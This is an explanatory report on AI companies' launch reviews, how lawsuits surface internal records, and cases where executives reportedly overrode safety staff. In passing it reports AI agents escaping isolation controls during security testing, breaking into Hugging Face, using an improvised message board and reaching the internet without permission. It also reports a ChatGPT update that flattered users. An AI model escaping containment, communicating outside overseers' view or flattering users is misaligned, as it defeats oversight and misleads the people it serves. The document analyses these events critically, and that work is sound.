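# When AI executives overrule safety staff, and how courts and regulators use the record

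## How AI products are approved and how a lawsuit obtains internal records

Companies that make artificial intelligence (AI) products employ safety staff to find, measure or reduce the harm those products may do. Senior leaders sometimes go ahead with a product decision that safety staff advised against. One such dispute, at Facebook's owner Meta, concerned AI companions, which are chatbots that play a character or keep up a personal relationship with the user. If someone later blames a product for an injury, the emails, chats and meeting notes from such a dispute can become evidence in a lawsuit or a government investigation. Most of the cases are in the United States. Few of those about generative AI (systems that produce text, images or speech) have reached a verdict, so the closest decided comparisons are recent trials over social media.

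### Who approves an AI product

A launch review is a company's internal process for deciding whether, when and with what limits to release a product. The process varies between companies, but the people involved are similar. A product team builds the feature and wants to ship it. Safety staff test it, policy staff write the rules for what it may say and to whom, and lawyers advise on what the law requires. The chief executive or a deputy reviews big or contested launches, and the board of directors, which oversees the chief executive, may also review the decision.

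Most reviews are routine. Meta reviews an average of 1,800 products, features and data practices a month, according to its *Privacy progress update*. *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, by Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products (Protti, 2026), describes privacy, safety, security and legal checks before launch, in which an AI system fills in much of the paperwork and usually does the first review. Human experts check its work and concentrate on new or high-impact cases. NPR (2025) reviewed internal documents about the change and reported that product teams would mostly complete a questionnaire and get an "instant decision" with a list of risks and requirements. According to the documents, Meta was considering automation even for AI safety and risks to young people; Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions. A launch approved this way may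 leave a form and a machine-generated list but no written opinion from a person.

The procedure is far more formal for the gravest risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI (2026) has since confirmed that the framework remains the foundation of its approach to such risks. Staff test a model and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. If the model is dangerous enough to need protections, they also write a Safeguards Report, which sets out how the harm could happen, which protections apply, how well they work and what risk remains. Both reports go to a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders from different departments. The group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the decision, including any decision to accept the remaining risk.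 Leadership can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The board can reverse the decision. An OpenAI executive who rejects the group's advice therefore breaks no rule, because the company's written procedure allows it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which deals with catastrophic risks, also leaves the decision to executives. In-house experts draft a Risk Report, and the company collects criticism of it from other staff. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer receive both before deciding. They then send the report, the criticism and their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a say in who sits on the board. At OpenAI, company leadership briefs the board's safety committee on the safety evaluations of major releases, as OpenAI explained when it made that committee independent. OpenAI's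 directors may therefore have to ask for the kind of written dissent that Anthropic's directors should receive with the report.

According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, approves models, while expert risk reviews and other forums handle the applications that use them. A person seeking records about harm from a chatbot is usually complaining about an application, and the file on the underlying model may contain nothing about it.

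An injury to one user also falls well below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, so the relevant review will often be the ordinary one for product updates. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes that process. The company runs automated tests, has in-house experts chat with the model (it calls these sessions "vibe checks"), runs safety tests that can block a launch, and then tries the new version on a small number of users. For its most advanced models it adds red teaming, which means deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave. In April 2025 the automated tests and the user trial of a ChatGPT update both looked good, but some of the expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update, found that it flattered users and validated their anger and doubts, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout. The company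 had no launch test for sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty, so it had no measure of sycophancy to weigh against the favourable trial results. OpenAI later described the launch as "the wrong call" and promised to let behaviour problems block future releases.

### The records a review leaves

The most deliberate record is the risk memo, in which safety staff describe a danger, estimate how likely and how serious it is, and recommend what to do. Test results show how many conversations the testers ran, how many went wrong, and which version of the model they used. The version is easy to overlook, but it can decide a dispute because engineers may change a model between the test and the release.

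Chat threads contain the arguments, often in blunter language than anyone would use in a memo. Meeting summaries contain someone's paraphrase of what participants said, and an executive quoted in one may never have seen it. Policy drafts are successive versions of the product's rules. Comparing two drafts can show that a restriction was removed, but not necessarily who removed it or why.

Some companies promise to keep such records. OpenAI commits to documenting the advisory group's decisions and reasoning. Anthropic commits to documenting staff reports that the company has broken its own policy, and the results of its investigations into them. The executive's reason for the final decision tends to be missing, since people can discuss it without writing it down.

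### The stages of a civil case

A civil case begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff describes the injury, says how the defendant caused it and asks the court for money or an order, according to U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases*. The plaintiff may be a person, a company or a government. New Mexico, for example, sued Meta in December 2023 over social media, not generative AI. The state alleged in its complaint that Meta had called its platforms safe for children despite repeated warnings from its own employees, according to the state's lawyers' summary in the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026). An allegation is a claim in a complaint or brief that no court has yet decided. Plaintiffs seldom have the company's files when they write the complaint, and often have to rely on leaks, former employees and the press.

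The defendant can answer the complaint or file a motion to dismiss it. According to U.S. Courts, the usual arguments for dismissal include that the court has no jurisdiction or that the law offers no remedy for what the plaintiff describes. When considering whether the law offers a remedy, the judge generally assumes that the alleged facts are true, so a plaintiff who survives the motion has not yet proved anything. Meta asked for dismissal several times. A Santa Fe judge refused on January 12, 2026, and set the trial for February 2, the public radio station KANW reported in *New Mexico v. Meta civil trial over child exploitation*. By then the state had been gathering documents and testimony for more than two years, so the stages of a lawsuit can overlap.

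Discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant records and answer questions under oath, is the main way for a plaintiff to get internal emails. Under *Rule 34* of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party can request almost any kind of document or electronically stored information that the other side possesses or controls, including chat messages, drawings and sound recordings. Attorney-client privilege lets the company withhold confidential communications made to obtain or give legal advice. Lawyers can also take depositions, in which they question a witness under oath before trial while a court reporter records every word. They can show an email to the executive who received it and ask whether he or she read it. All this happens in private. Journalists have no right to attend depositions, and U.S. Courts notes that the evidence exchanged in discovery is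 not part of the trial record.

After discovery, either side can move for summary judgment, asking the judge to decide all or part of the case without a trial because the facts that matter are not in dispute. The Nebraska Supreme Court gives the example of a traffic accident in which the witnesses agree where the cars and stop signs were, and the only question left for the judge is who had the right of way. Lawyers attach documents to these motions, and internal emails often first become public this way.

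At trial, the judge decides which evidence to admit under rules on relevance and hearsay (a statement made outside the courtroom and offered to prove that it is true). A jury then decides the facts, or the judge does in a "bench" trial. New Mexico's case against Meta had both. The jury found Meta liable for 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act at $5,000 each, a total of $375 million. In the bench trial, the judge ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance and added $567 million to pay for remedies.

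The court then enters judgment, the formal order that states who won and what the loser must pay or do. The loser can appeal. Appeals judges hear no witnesses and mostly look for legal mistakes. Under *Rule 52* of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, they must accept a trial judge's findings of fact unless they are "clearly erroneous", partly because the trial judge saw the witnesses testify.

### Two standards of proof

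In most civil disputes, the plaintiff has to show that a claim is more likely true than not, a standard called preponderance of the evidence. The Ninth Circuit's *1.6 Burden of Proof*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western states, uses the phrase "more probably true than not true". If the evidence is evenly balanced, the party that has to prove the point loses on it. The U.S. District Court for the District of Vermont's *Burden of Proof* applies the standard to each element of a claim separately, so a plaintiff with excellent proof that a company knew of a danger can still lose without proof that the danger caused the injury.

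Some facts must be proved by clear and convincing evidence, which the Ninth Circuit's *1.7 Burden of Proof* defines as evidence that leaves jurors with a firm belief that the fact is highly probable. This standard is higher than "more likely than not", as Cantil-Sakauye (2020) wrote for the California Supreme Court in *Conservatorship of the Person of O.B*, and lower than the criminal standard of proof beyond a reasonable doubt. It applies only to particular facts, which the judge identifies for jurors under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 201. Highly Probable* (2025). In California, those include the facts that justify punitive damages, which a defendant pays as punishment and deterrence, in addition to compensation for the harm.

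Suppose jurors think it about 60 percent likely that a vice president read a warning before launch. (The figure is only illustrative, because courts do not use percentages.) The jurors should treat this fact as proved if the standard is "more likely than not", but not if it is "clear and convincing". The same email can therefore be enough evidence for compensation but not for punitive damages.

### A scale of evidential status

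An internal email can become public at any stage of this process, and how much a reader should conclude from it depends on the stage. Larkfield, an invented company, sells an AI companion. On March 3 a safety researcher writes to the vice president for product: "In 31 of 200 test chats the character told the user to stop taking prescribed medicine. I recommend we delay." Larkfield launches on March 10. A user stops taking her medicine, falls ill and sues.

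| Status | What happens to the Larkfield email | What a careful reader can say |
|---|---|---|
| Press report from unnamed sources | A newspaper cites two former employees, whom it does not name, about a warning | Somebody told a reporter that there was a warning |
| Allegation | The user's complaint states that Larkfield's leaders knew of the danger | The plaintiff claims this and Larkfield may deny it |
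| Document filed in court | After discovery, her lawyers attach the email to a motion | Unless Larkfield disputes that the email is genuine, the researcher wrote these words on this date |
| Sworn testimony | The vice president testifies that she read it on March 4 and believed engineers had fixed the fault | A witness has given this account under penalty of perjury |
| Finding | The jury decides that Larkfield knew of the danger before launch | The fact counts as decided in this case |
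| Finding upheld on appeal | Appeals judges leave the jury's decision in place | The finding has survived a challenge, though nobody has heard the witnesses again |

The scale ranks claims by how far the legal process has tested them, which is not quite the same as how convincing they are. An email written before anyone thought of a lawsuit may well persuade a jury more than the vice president's memory of it three years later. Filing the email in court also doesn't show that 31 in 200 was correct, or that the test chats resembled real ones.

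Two levels can also rest on a single source. If the complaint only repeats the newspaper story, both depend on the same two former employees. Press reports also vary in strength. NPR had read internal Meta documents, so its account was better supported than rumour, but its readers still relied on NPR's selection from them.

A verdict may not show what the jury thought of a particular piece of evidence. Larkfield's jury may answer only "yes" when asked whether the company was negligent, and nobody outside the jury room will know what the jurors made of the email. Similarly, a verdict against Meta in New Mexico does not mean that the jury accepted every allegation about employee warnings. A finding can also favour the company. Larkfield's jury, for example, might have believed the vice president about the repair.

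The overwhelming majority of civil cases end before trial, U.S. Courts reports, through a judge's ruling or a settlement whose terms often stay private. A settlement normally leaves the facts undecided, because the defendant usually pays without admitting anything and no judge or jury rules on what happened. If Larkfield settles a week after the complaint, the public may never see the email, but if it settles after the vice president's deposition, the email remains a filed document with one witness's explanation attached.

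## What counts as an executive override

Larkfield launched its AI companion after the vice president had read the researcher's advice to delay. Most people would say that she overruled her safety staff. People also say staff were "overruled" when they recommended nothing specific, or when no executive heard about the problem. A stricter definition excludes those cases by requiring both a specific recommendation and an executive who knew about the problem.

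An executive override is a decision that meets five conditions:

1. Someone made a specific recommendation, such as delaying a launch, adding a safeguard or calling the police.
2. That person belonged to the safety staff.
3. The recommendation reached somebody with authority to accept or reject it.
4. The person with authority decided against it.
5. The decision shaped the product or the company's conduct.

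Under this definition, the vice president overrode the researcher when she refused the requested delay, even if she thought, as she testified, that engineers had fixed the fault. That belief matters to whether she was right to refuse.

### Cases that fall short

If the researcher had written only, "I'm not comfortable with this character," the email would have recorded general unease, with no recommendation for the vice president to accept or reject. Such unease can be well founded, as it was when testers told OpenAI in April 2025 that a ChatGPT update "felt" slightly off.

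Some complaints are more specific than that but still don't describe a rejected proposal. In *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, five people said that staff had taken security concerns to OpenAI's top leaders and board, beginning before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. One concern was that anyone with access to the company's code could see technical details of many projects. Some staff came away believing that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security, but that belief, even if correct, does not identify a specific decision. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security.

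Safety staff can also disagree among themselves. If one Larkfield researcher wants a delay and another thinks a filter on medical topics is enough, the vice president has to decide against one of them. After a launch with the filter, the first researcher may sincerely remember being overruled, while the second may remember that the safety team supported the launch.

If the vice president never opens the email, or reads it and never answers, the launch at Larkfield goes ahead because nobody stops it. This counts as an ignored warning rather than an override. An awkward consequence of the definition is that an executive who never replies to warnings never overrides anyone. But the definition doesn't rank disputes by blame, and ignoring a warning can be worse than considering it and saying no.

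A compromise is harder to classify. The vice president might keep the launch date but stop the character from discussing medicine. The researcher would not get the delay, but users would be protected from the danger it was meant to address. Adding only a line of small print telling users to consult a doctor would hardly count as a compromise.

An executive can also shorten the testing schedule. The researcher asks for two more weeks of testing and gets four days. If the team works through the weekend and completes every planned test, the refusal is not an override, because it changed neither the tests nor the product. It would count as one if the team had to drop a third of the tests, since it would then have shaped the company's conduct. When testing time was tight before the launch of OpenAI's GPT-4o model in 2024, company leaders agreed to a "fallback plan", according to an OpenAI representative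 quoted in the Sun Journal.

### The monitoring emails

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). On September 29 the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months earlier, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives told them that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The two employees said the company added no security protocols in response.

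The article, reprinted by Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), says that the employees "were ignored", but it also reports that when they asked for better monitoring, they were told the tests had to proceed quickly. That answer is close to a refusal, so "overruled" is probably more accurate. It is also more damaging to the executives, because a person who answers a warning has presumably read it.

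Times reporters viewed messages in which the employees set out their worries, but the article gives no separate source for the executives' reply, which may come from the same messages or from the employees' recollection. The statement that nothing changed comes from the employees, who were unnamed and not authorised to speak publicly. It is also unclear what they asked for. A complaint that monitoring is inadequate implies that there should be more of it, but it does not give an executive a specific measure to approve, such as "put a person on watch during every overnight run".

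凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), a longer Chinese rendering of the article, includes OpenAI's response. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company takes all security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. He also said it had slowed some AI development and recognised that it needed to improve its safety practices faster. In these statements, he did not dispute the emails. Employees told the Times that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, make many of the daily security decisions, while the chief executive, Sam Altman, is not closely involved. Their account suggests who had the authority to act, but does not show who received the emails.

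Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, has called the break-ins accidents that happened on his watch. He blamed flawed testing procedures that the company has since dropped, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises his interview with MIT Technology Review. His admission supports the employees' general complaint about testing, but it does not establish that the monitoring they wanted would have prevented the break-in.

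Some monitoring was already in place, and people misjudged what it found. A security tool raised an alert on June 27, and on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop, according to OpenAI's technical report as described in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, an internal team had seen an agent (a model working through a task on its own) using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know about the message board. On the company's account, no executive overruled anyone on either occasion. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed over the incident, alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs of the agents' escape, but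 missing a sign would not count as an executive override.

### The Tumbler Ridge referral

In June 2025, OpenAI's systems for detecting misuse flagged a ChatGPT account whose user had been describing gun violence. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. In February 2026, according to Canadian police, the same person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026).

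The Wall Street Journal then reported that about a dozen employees had debated what to do about the account. According to The Standard's summary, some of them thought the posts pointed to real violence and urged company leaders to alert the authorities, but the leaders decided against it. The Decoder also reports that staff appealed to senior management. But Fortune (2026), citing the same newspaper, says the staff themselves "ultimately decided not to". If leaders rejected a request from some of the staff, this was an override, at least of those who wanted a referral, but if the group made the decision itself, the more cautious safety staff lost a disagreement with their colleagues and no executive was involved.

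The accounts on both sides all derive from one newspaper's reporting, so counting them does not help. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* adopts the version in which leaders decided, but Edelson is a plaintiffs' law firm and has an interest in that version.

OpenAI has confirmed part of the story, telling reporters that it had considered alerting the Canadian authorities, according to MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026). The police confirmed that the company contacted them after the attack. OpenAI also said that the account's activity did not meet its threshold for a referral. The Decoder quotes that threshold as a "credible and imminent" risk of serious physical harm to others, while The Standard quotes it as a "credible or imminent" plan for such harm. A credible threat that was not imminent would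 meet only the second version. Without the exact rule and the staff's reasons, it is hard to know whether staff thought the posts met the threshold or thought the threshold was too high.

In April 2026 Altman apologised to the town in a letter that acknowledged its "harm and irreversible loss", Fortune reported. In apologising, he accepted that the company should answer for what it failed to do, but he did not say who made the decision.

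### ChatGPT's adult mode

Altman announced in October 2025 that OpenAI would relax some of ChatGPT's restrictions and let "verified adults" have erotic conversations with it, according to The American Bazaar. Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president of product policy, opposed the plan. OpenAI fired her in early January 2026, after she took a leave of absence. The company told her it was firing her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an accusation she calls "absolutely false", according to The Currency, citing the Journal. OpenAI denies that the dismissal was related to issues she raised, according to TechSpot.

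Beiermeister was an executive herself, but her job still fits the definition of safety staff if product policy meant, as it does in most companies, writing the rules for what the product may do. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI fires executive who opposed ‘Adult Mode’ for alleged discrimination* (2026), a brief item in an e-commerce newsletter, lists her objections as harm to users' well-being and to child safety. Restricting the feature to verified adults addresses the worry about children if the verification works, but it does not help an adult who becomes unhealthily attached to a chatbot.

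The order of events is a weak point in the case for an override. If Beiermeister advised against the feature before Altman announced it in October, he may have been rejecting her advice. If she objected only afterwards, the possible override is a later decision to continue despite her objection, and the case would need evidence of who made that decision and when. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*, the Journal relied on anonymous sources for the sequence of events that ended in her dismissal.

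The feature was still a plan when the Journal's story appeared in February 2026. An executive's refusal to drop a plan affects the product only if the company later builds it roughly as planned. If OpenAI dropped the feature, or released it with the protections Beiermeister wanted, there would have been a dispute, but the version she opposed would never have reached users.

The reason for her dismissal must be proved separately from the override, because an employer can override someone's advice and keep them on, or later fire them for unrelated misconduct. Whether a dismissal punishes dissent is a question for retaliation law. The same question applies to three more members of OpenAI's safety team, whom the company fired in the autumn of 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

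The table sets the evidence in each dispute against the definition.

| Condition | Monitoring emails | Tumbler Ridge | Adult mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific recommendation | Partly documented: the Times saw the worry, but the exact request is unclear | Reported by the Journal: contact the police | Reported by the Journal: opposition to the feature |
| Made by safety staff | Unclear: the Times calls them "employees" | Likely, since they were assessing a flagged account | Likely, given Beiermeister's post |
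| Reached someone with authority | Reported by the Times: "top executives" | Disputed between summaries of the Journal's report | Unclear |
| Decision against it | Reported by the Times, perhaps from the emails | OpenAI confirms that it made no referral; who decided is disputed | Altman publicly backed the feature; his answer to her advice is unclear |
| Shaped product or conduct | Unnamed employees say that nothing changed | Confirmed: police heard from OpenAI only after the attack | Not by February 2026 |

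The monitoring emails come closest to a documented override, and publishing the full exchange could resolve most of the remaining questions. The Tumbler Ridge case would qualify if leaders made the decision. The adult-mode dispute has the best-known dissenter but the weakest public evidence that anyone with authority considered and rejected her advice.

### Whether an override is a fault

Companies pay executives to weigh risk against other aims. With adult mode, one of those aims was to meet a demand that rivals were already serving. Fortune (2025) cites a survey of 6,000 regular AI users in which "companionship and therapy" was the most common use, and notes that Elon Musk's xAI already offered a highly sexualised character. Altman also made a non-commercial argument, that OpenAI should treat adults as adults. A chief executive has a duty to weigh both considerations, while a child-safety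 specialist has no particular duty to weigh either. If every safety recommendation were binding, the safety staff would in effect run the company, and they would have little reason to consider the downsides of excessive caution.

Staff advice can also be wrong. In Larkfield's tests, 31 of 200 chats, or 15.5 percent, were bad. If 1,000 users a week mention their medicine, and real conversations go like the tests, the character will tell about 155 of them to stop taking it. No sensible executive would launch at that rate. But if the researcher had deliberately provoked the character, the true figure might be two or three a week, and a filter might catch those. The vice president would need to ask how the tests worked before she could judge the recommendation.

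Hindsight may make the staff look more reliable than they were. The public learned about the Tumbler Ridge account because of the attack, while flagged users who never hurt anyone don't make the news. If, hypothetically, staff urged a police referral for 50 accounts, leaders refused every time, and one of the 50 users later killed people, the staff would have been wrong about the other 49. The leaders could still have been wrong to refuse. Many people would accept 49 unnecessary police visits to prevent a massacre, though others would worry about a company reporting private conversations on such weak evidence. One terrible outcome is therefore a poor measure of how well either group judges risk.

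A list of overrides also omits the advice executives accept. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI said in late September 2026 that it would not release its GPT-6.1 Astra model because researchers had raised safety concerns. A fair assessment of the company's leaders would include that decision along with the monitoring emails.

The critics also have a serious case. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the industry, wrote after the Times report that OpenAI's management should be replaced. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026), he argues roughly that the company knew of the danger, went ahead and caused chaos. He moves too quickly from the warning to the blame, because he leaves out what better monitoring would have cost and whether it would have worked.

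A better argument is based on who bears the risk. OpenAI stood to gain from releasing its models on time, while Hugging Face, which had no say in the schedule, suffered the break-in. An executive weighing the company's gain against an outsider's loss is tempted to favor the company, and competition adds to that temptation. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", according to AsiaOne. Safety staff are among the few people inside the company whose job is to consider the risk to outsiders, so an executive who rejects their advice ought to have a reason that addresses the danger they described.

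By that standard, an override is not a fault in itself, but the reply to the monitoring emails looks bad. As reported, it was about the release date. It included no claim that the existing monitoring was good enough or that the models were too weak to do much harm, either of which would at least have addressed the warning. A fuller version of the emails might include such a claim.

The precaution would have taken resources. Chen said OpenAI has since moved between 5 and 10 percent of its computing resources from training toward safety, according to *Media Monitor*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by November the company was monitoring its models across most internal and external uses. Those changes go well beyond anything the two employees are known to have requested. They help explain why an executive hesitated in the spring, but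 they also weaken the argument that closer monitoring was impractical.

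## Why safety staff and executives disagree

When two OpenAI employees asked for better monitoring, executives reportedly responded by citing the release schedule. Deadlines cause many of these disputes, but seldom on their own. Executives and safety staff also measure success differently, want different amounts of proof before acting on a danger, and disagree about how far a company should protect adults from their own choices. When the two sides can't agree, safety staff rarely have the authority to insist on their view.

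### Different measures of success

A company can measure its users, their time on the product and its revenue every day, but it cannot count the injuries that a safeguard prevented. When a researcher delays a launch by a month, the lost usage and revenue are therefore easy to see, while the benefit may never appear in any report. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people who worked on AI ethics in technology companies. Interviewees found ethics hard to quantify, while their employers used metrics to set goals and reward staff.

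One such metric at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of the chatbot Grok, was "user active seconds", the time people spent talking to the chatbot. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, reported that Musk repeatedly promoted the metric in meetings in 2025. That year xAI also released Ani, an AI companion instructed to be "EXTREMELY JEALOUS" and to expect the user's undivided adoration. A user who talked to Ani compulsively would have raised the metric, whether or not the attachment was good for them.

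### The April 2025 ChatGPT update

User approval helped make OpenAI's April 2025 update sycophantic, and was also part of the company's reason for releasing it. Developers finish training a chatbot by scoring its answers and adjusting the model to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one, and OpenAI believes that the changes in the update, taken together, weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy. In the trial before launch, OpenAI looked at thumbs-up ratings again, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so a model that had learned to please users was likely to do well.

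OpenAI's expert testers were experienced model designers, but they could offer only a feeling about the model. Some of them worried more about a change in its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but nobody explicitly flagged it during the hands-on tests. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered malicious users, and no rule made the testers' feeling a reason to stop the launch.

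OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold the update back "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update because the people in the trial liked it.

Executives may favor a user trial over expert testers because the trial's result looks more certain. Suppose 1,000 people try an update and 62 percent prefer it to the old version, while three out of ten expert testers say it feels wrong. The margin of error on the 62 percent is about three percentage points, so the company can be confident that most users like the update, and the testers' unease looks like a matter of taste by comparison. But the trial measured only whether people liked the model. A trial ten times larger would measure that more precisely and still not show whether the model was urging somebody into an impulsive decision.

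Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, thought OpenAI's biggest miss was to let automated tests and user trials "overrule" testers' vibe checks. "Overrule" is a little strong, since OpenAI's account mentions no tester who asked for a delay. The AI newsletter Interconnects is more sympathetic. It says that models often seem weird during development, that testers can talk themselves into believing a model is good or bad, and that OpenAI had something like hundreds of signals to check. These difficulties explain the decision better than they excuse it, because OpenAI already knew that sycophancy was a risk and had built no launch test for it. Good scores on the other tests were therefore weak evidence that the testers were imagining things.

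Releasing a product on little evidence is easier to defend if the company can undo the release. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore the old version. It has promised to let behaviour problems block future releases, even when the signals are qualitative. Someone will still have to judge whose concerns should block a release, because a company that stopped whenever any tester felt uneasy would release very little.

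### Deadlines and the GPT-4o launch

Once a company fixes a launch date, any delay in finishing the model leaves less time for testing. Competition makes the date harder to move, because an executive who delays may lose customers to a rival, whose executives face the same pressure.

In spring 2024, OpenAI's leaders set a May launch date for GPT-4o, the company's first big chance to apply its new tests for catastrophic risks, such as help with building biological weapons. Three people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post, in an article carried by the Sun Journal, that some safety staff felt pressure to speed through the tests. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before testing began, and testers compressed the work into a single week despite complaints from employees.

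The company disputed this. Its spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said OpenAI "didn’t cut corners on our safety process", though she recognised that the launch had been stressful for staff. She said OpenAI had tested the model extensively and had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. A representative of the preparedness team, which handled the catastrophic-risk tests, conceded that the timing was "squeezed" but said a week was enough to complete them. His team had held dry runs, lined up human evaluators in different cities and warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time with the results. He had also agreed with Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and other leaders that OpenAI would launch an earlier, already tested version of GPT-4o if the tests turned up anything alarming.

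The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The employees expected GPT-4o to pass, but many were dismayed that the company treated its new procedure as an afterthought. The fallback plan was a sensible answer to the risk of a failed test, but it did not protect against a fault that a hurried team might overlook, and it gave the advisory group no extra time to think. OpenAI more or less accepted the criticism of the schedule. The representative said his team was rethinking its whole approach, and Held said the company would allow more time in future.

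It is unclear how much competition influenced the launch date. According to the article, which doesn't mention a rival, OpenAI's leaders set the date. Google held its developer conference the day after the launch, and the parents of Adam Raine, who are suing OpenAI over their son's suicide, allege that the company rushed to launch before Google. A date that leaders chose for another reason would leave just as little time for testing.

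### How much proof is enough

Two people can agree on how likely a harm is and still disagree about what to do. Suppose that delaying Larkfield's companion would cost $2 million, and that launching now might cause $50 million of harm, which the delay would prevent. Delay is then worthwhile if the chance of harm is above 4 percent (2 divided by 50). The researcher thinks the chance is 20 percent and says wait. The vice president agrees with that estimate but says launch, because she wants evidence that harm is more likely than not before she delays. There is little evidence about a new product because hardly anyone has used it yet. She may care about users as much as he does, but she is mistakenly treating a decision about a future risk like a verdict about a past event.

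In practice nobody knows the figure is 20 percent. An executive hears many warnings from people whose job is to look for danger, and she may reasonably suspect some of their estimates are too high. Asking for numbers is a natural way to sort the warnings, but it works badly when the danger is new and nobody has measured it.

The classic study of this problem concerns the space shuttle Challenger. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch the next morning. They feared that cold would stiffen the O-rings, the rubber seals in the rocket joints. NASA managers challenged the data, pointing out that hot gas had leaked past the seals on a warm day as well as on the coldest one. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, said he could not quantify the danger and knew only that the cold was "away from goodness".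 Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), which draws on interviews and the archives of the official investigation, concludes that the managers who approved the launch had largely followed NASA's rules. Vaughan, a sociologist, had expected to find misconduct. Engineers, including those at the booster manufacturer Thiokol, had found damaged O-rings after earlier flights, analysed the damage and judged the risk acceptable, and the flights continued. Each judgement made the next one easier, a process Vaughan called the "normalization of deviance". By 1986 damaged seals were familiar, and anyone who wanted to reverse the accepted view needed quantitative evidence.

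Vaughan's explanation is a serious alternative to knowing wrongdoing because both can leave the same record of a warning, a meeting and a launch. Telling them apart requires evidence of what the managers believed. OpenAI's April 2025 update looks closer to Vaughan's explanation, since nothing in the company's account suggests that anyone thought the model was harmful and released it anyway.

Managers who follow the rules can still decide badly. Boisjoly testified that engineers normally had to show a launch was safe, but this time they had to prove it was unsafe. The presidential commission on the accident found signs of O-ring damage after every launch below 61°F (16°C), compared with four of the 21 launches in warmer weather. The numbers the managers wanted were therefore already in the flight records, but in the discussion that evening people had compared only the flights with damage.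 OpenAI could likewise have built a sycophancy test before April 2025, which might have given the testers a measurement of their own.

### Grok and the argument from user choice

Some disagreements are about values, so even perfect evidence would not settle them. A researcher and an executive might agree on how many adults will come to depend on an AI companion and still disagree about whether the company should allow it. Altman's argument for ChatGPT's adult mode, that OpenAI should treat adults as adults, is about values. Musk goes further and regards many restrictions on AI models as censorship.

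In late December 2025, users of Musk's social network X found they could ask Grok to "undress" people in photographs. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, analysed more than 20,000 of Grok's images from the week around Christmas and New Year. Of those that depicted people, 53 percent showed someone in underwear, a bikini or similar clothing, and 2 percent showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. Siddiqui and colleagues reported that another non-profit, the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, of which 23,000 appeared to depict children.

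*Elon Musk's xAI under fire for failing to rein in 'digital undressing'*, a January 2026 CNN report by Gold, describes a dispute inside the company over guardrails, the limits on what a model will produce. A source with knowledge of xAI said Musk had pushed back against guardrails and had long been unhappy about "over-censoring". The same source said that in the weeks before the scandal, Musk told a staff meeting he was unhappy with the restrictions on Grok's image and video generator. A second source said staff had consistently raised concerns about inappropriate content, including with Musk himself.

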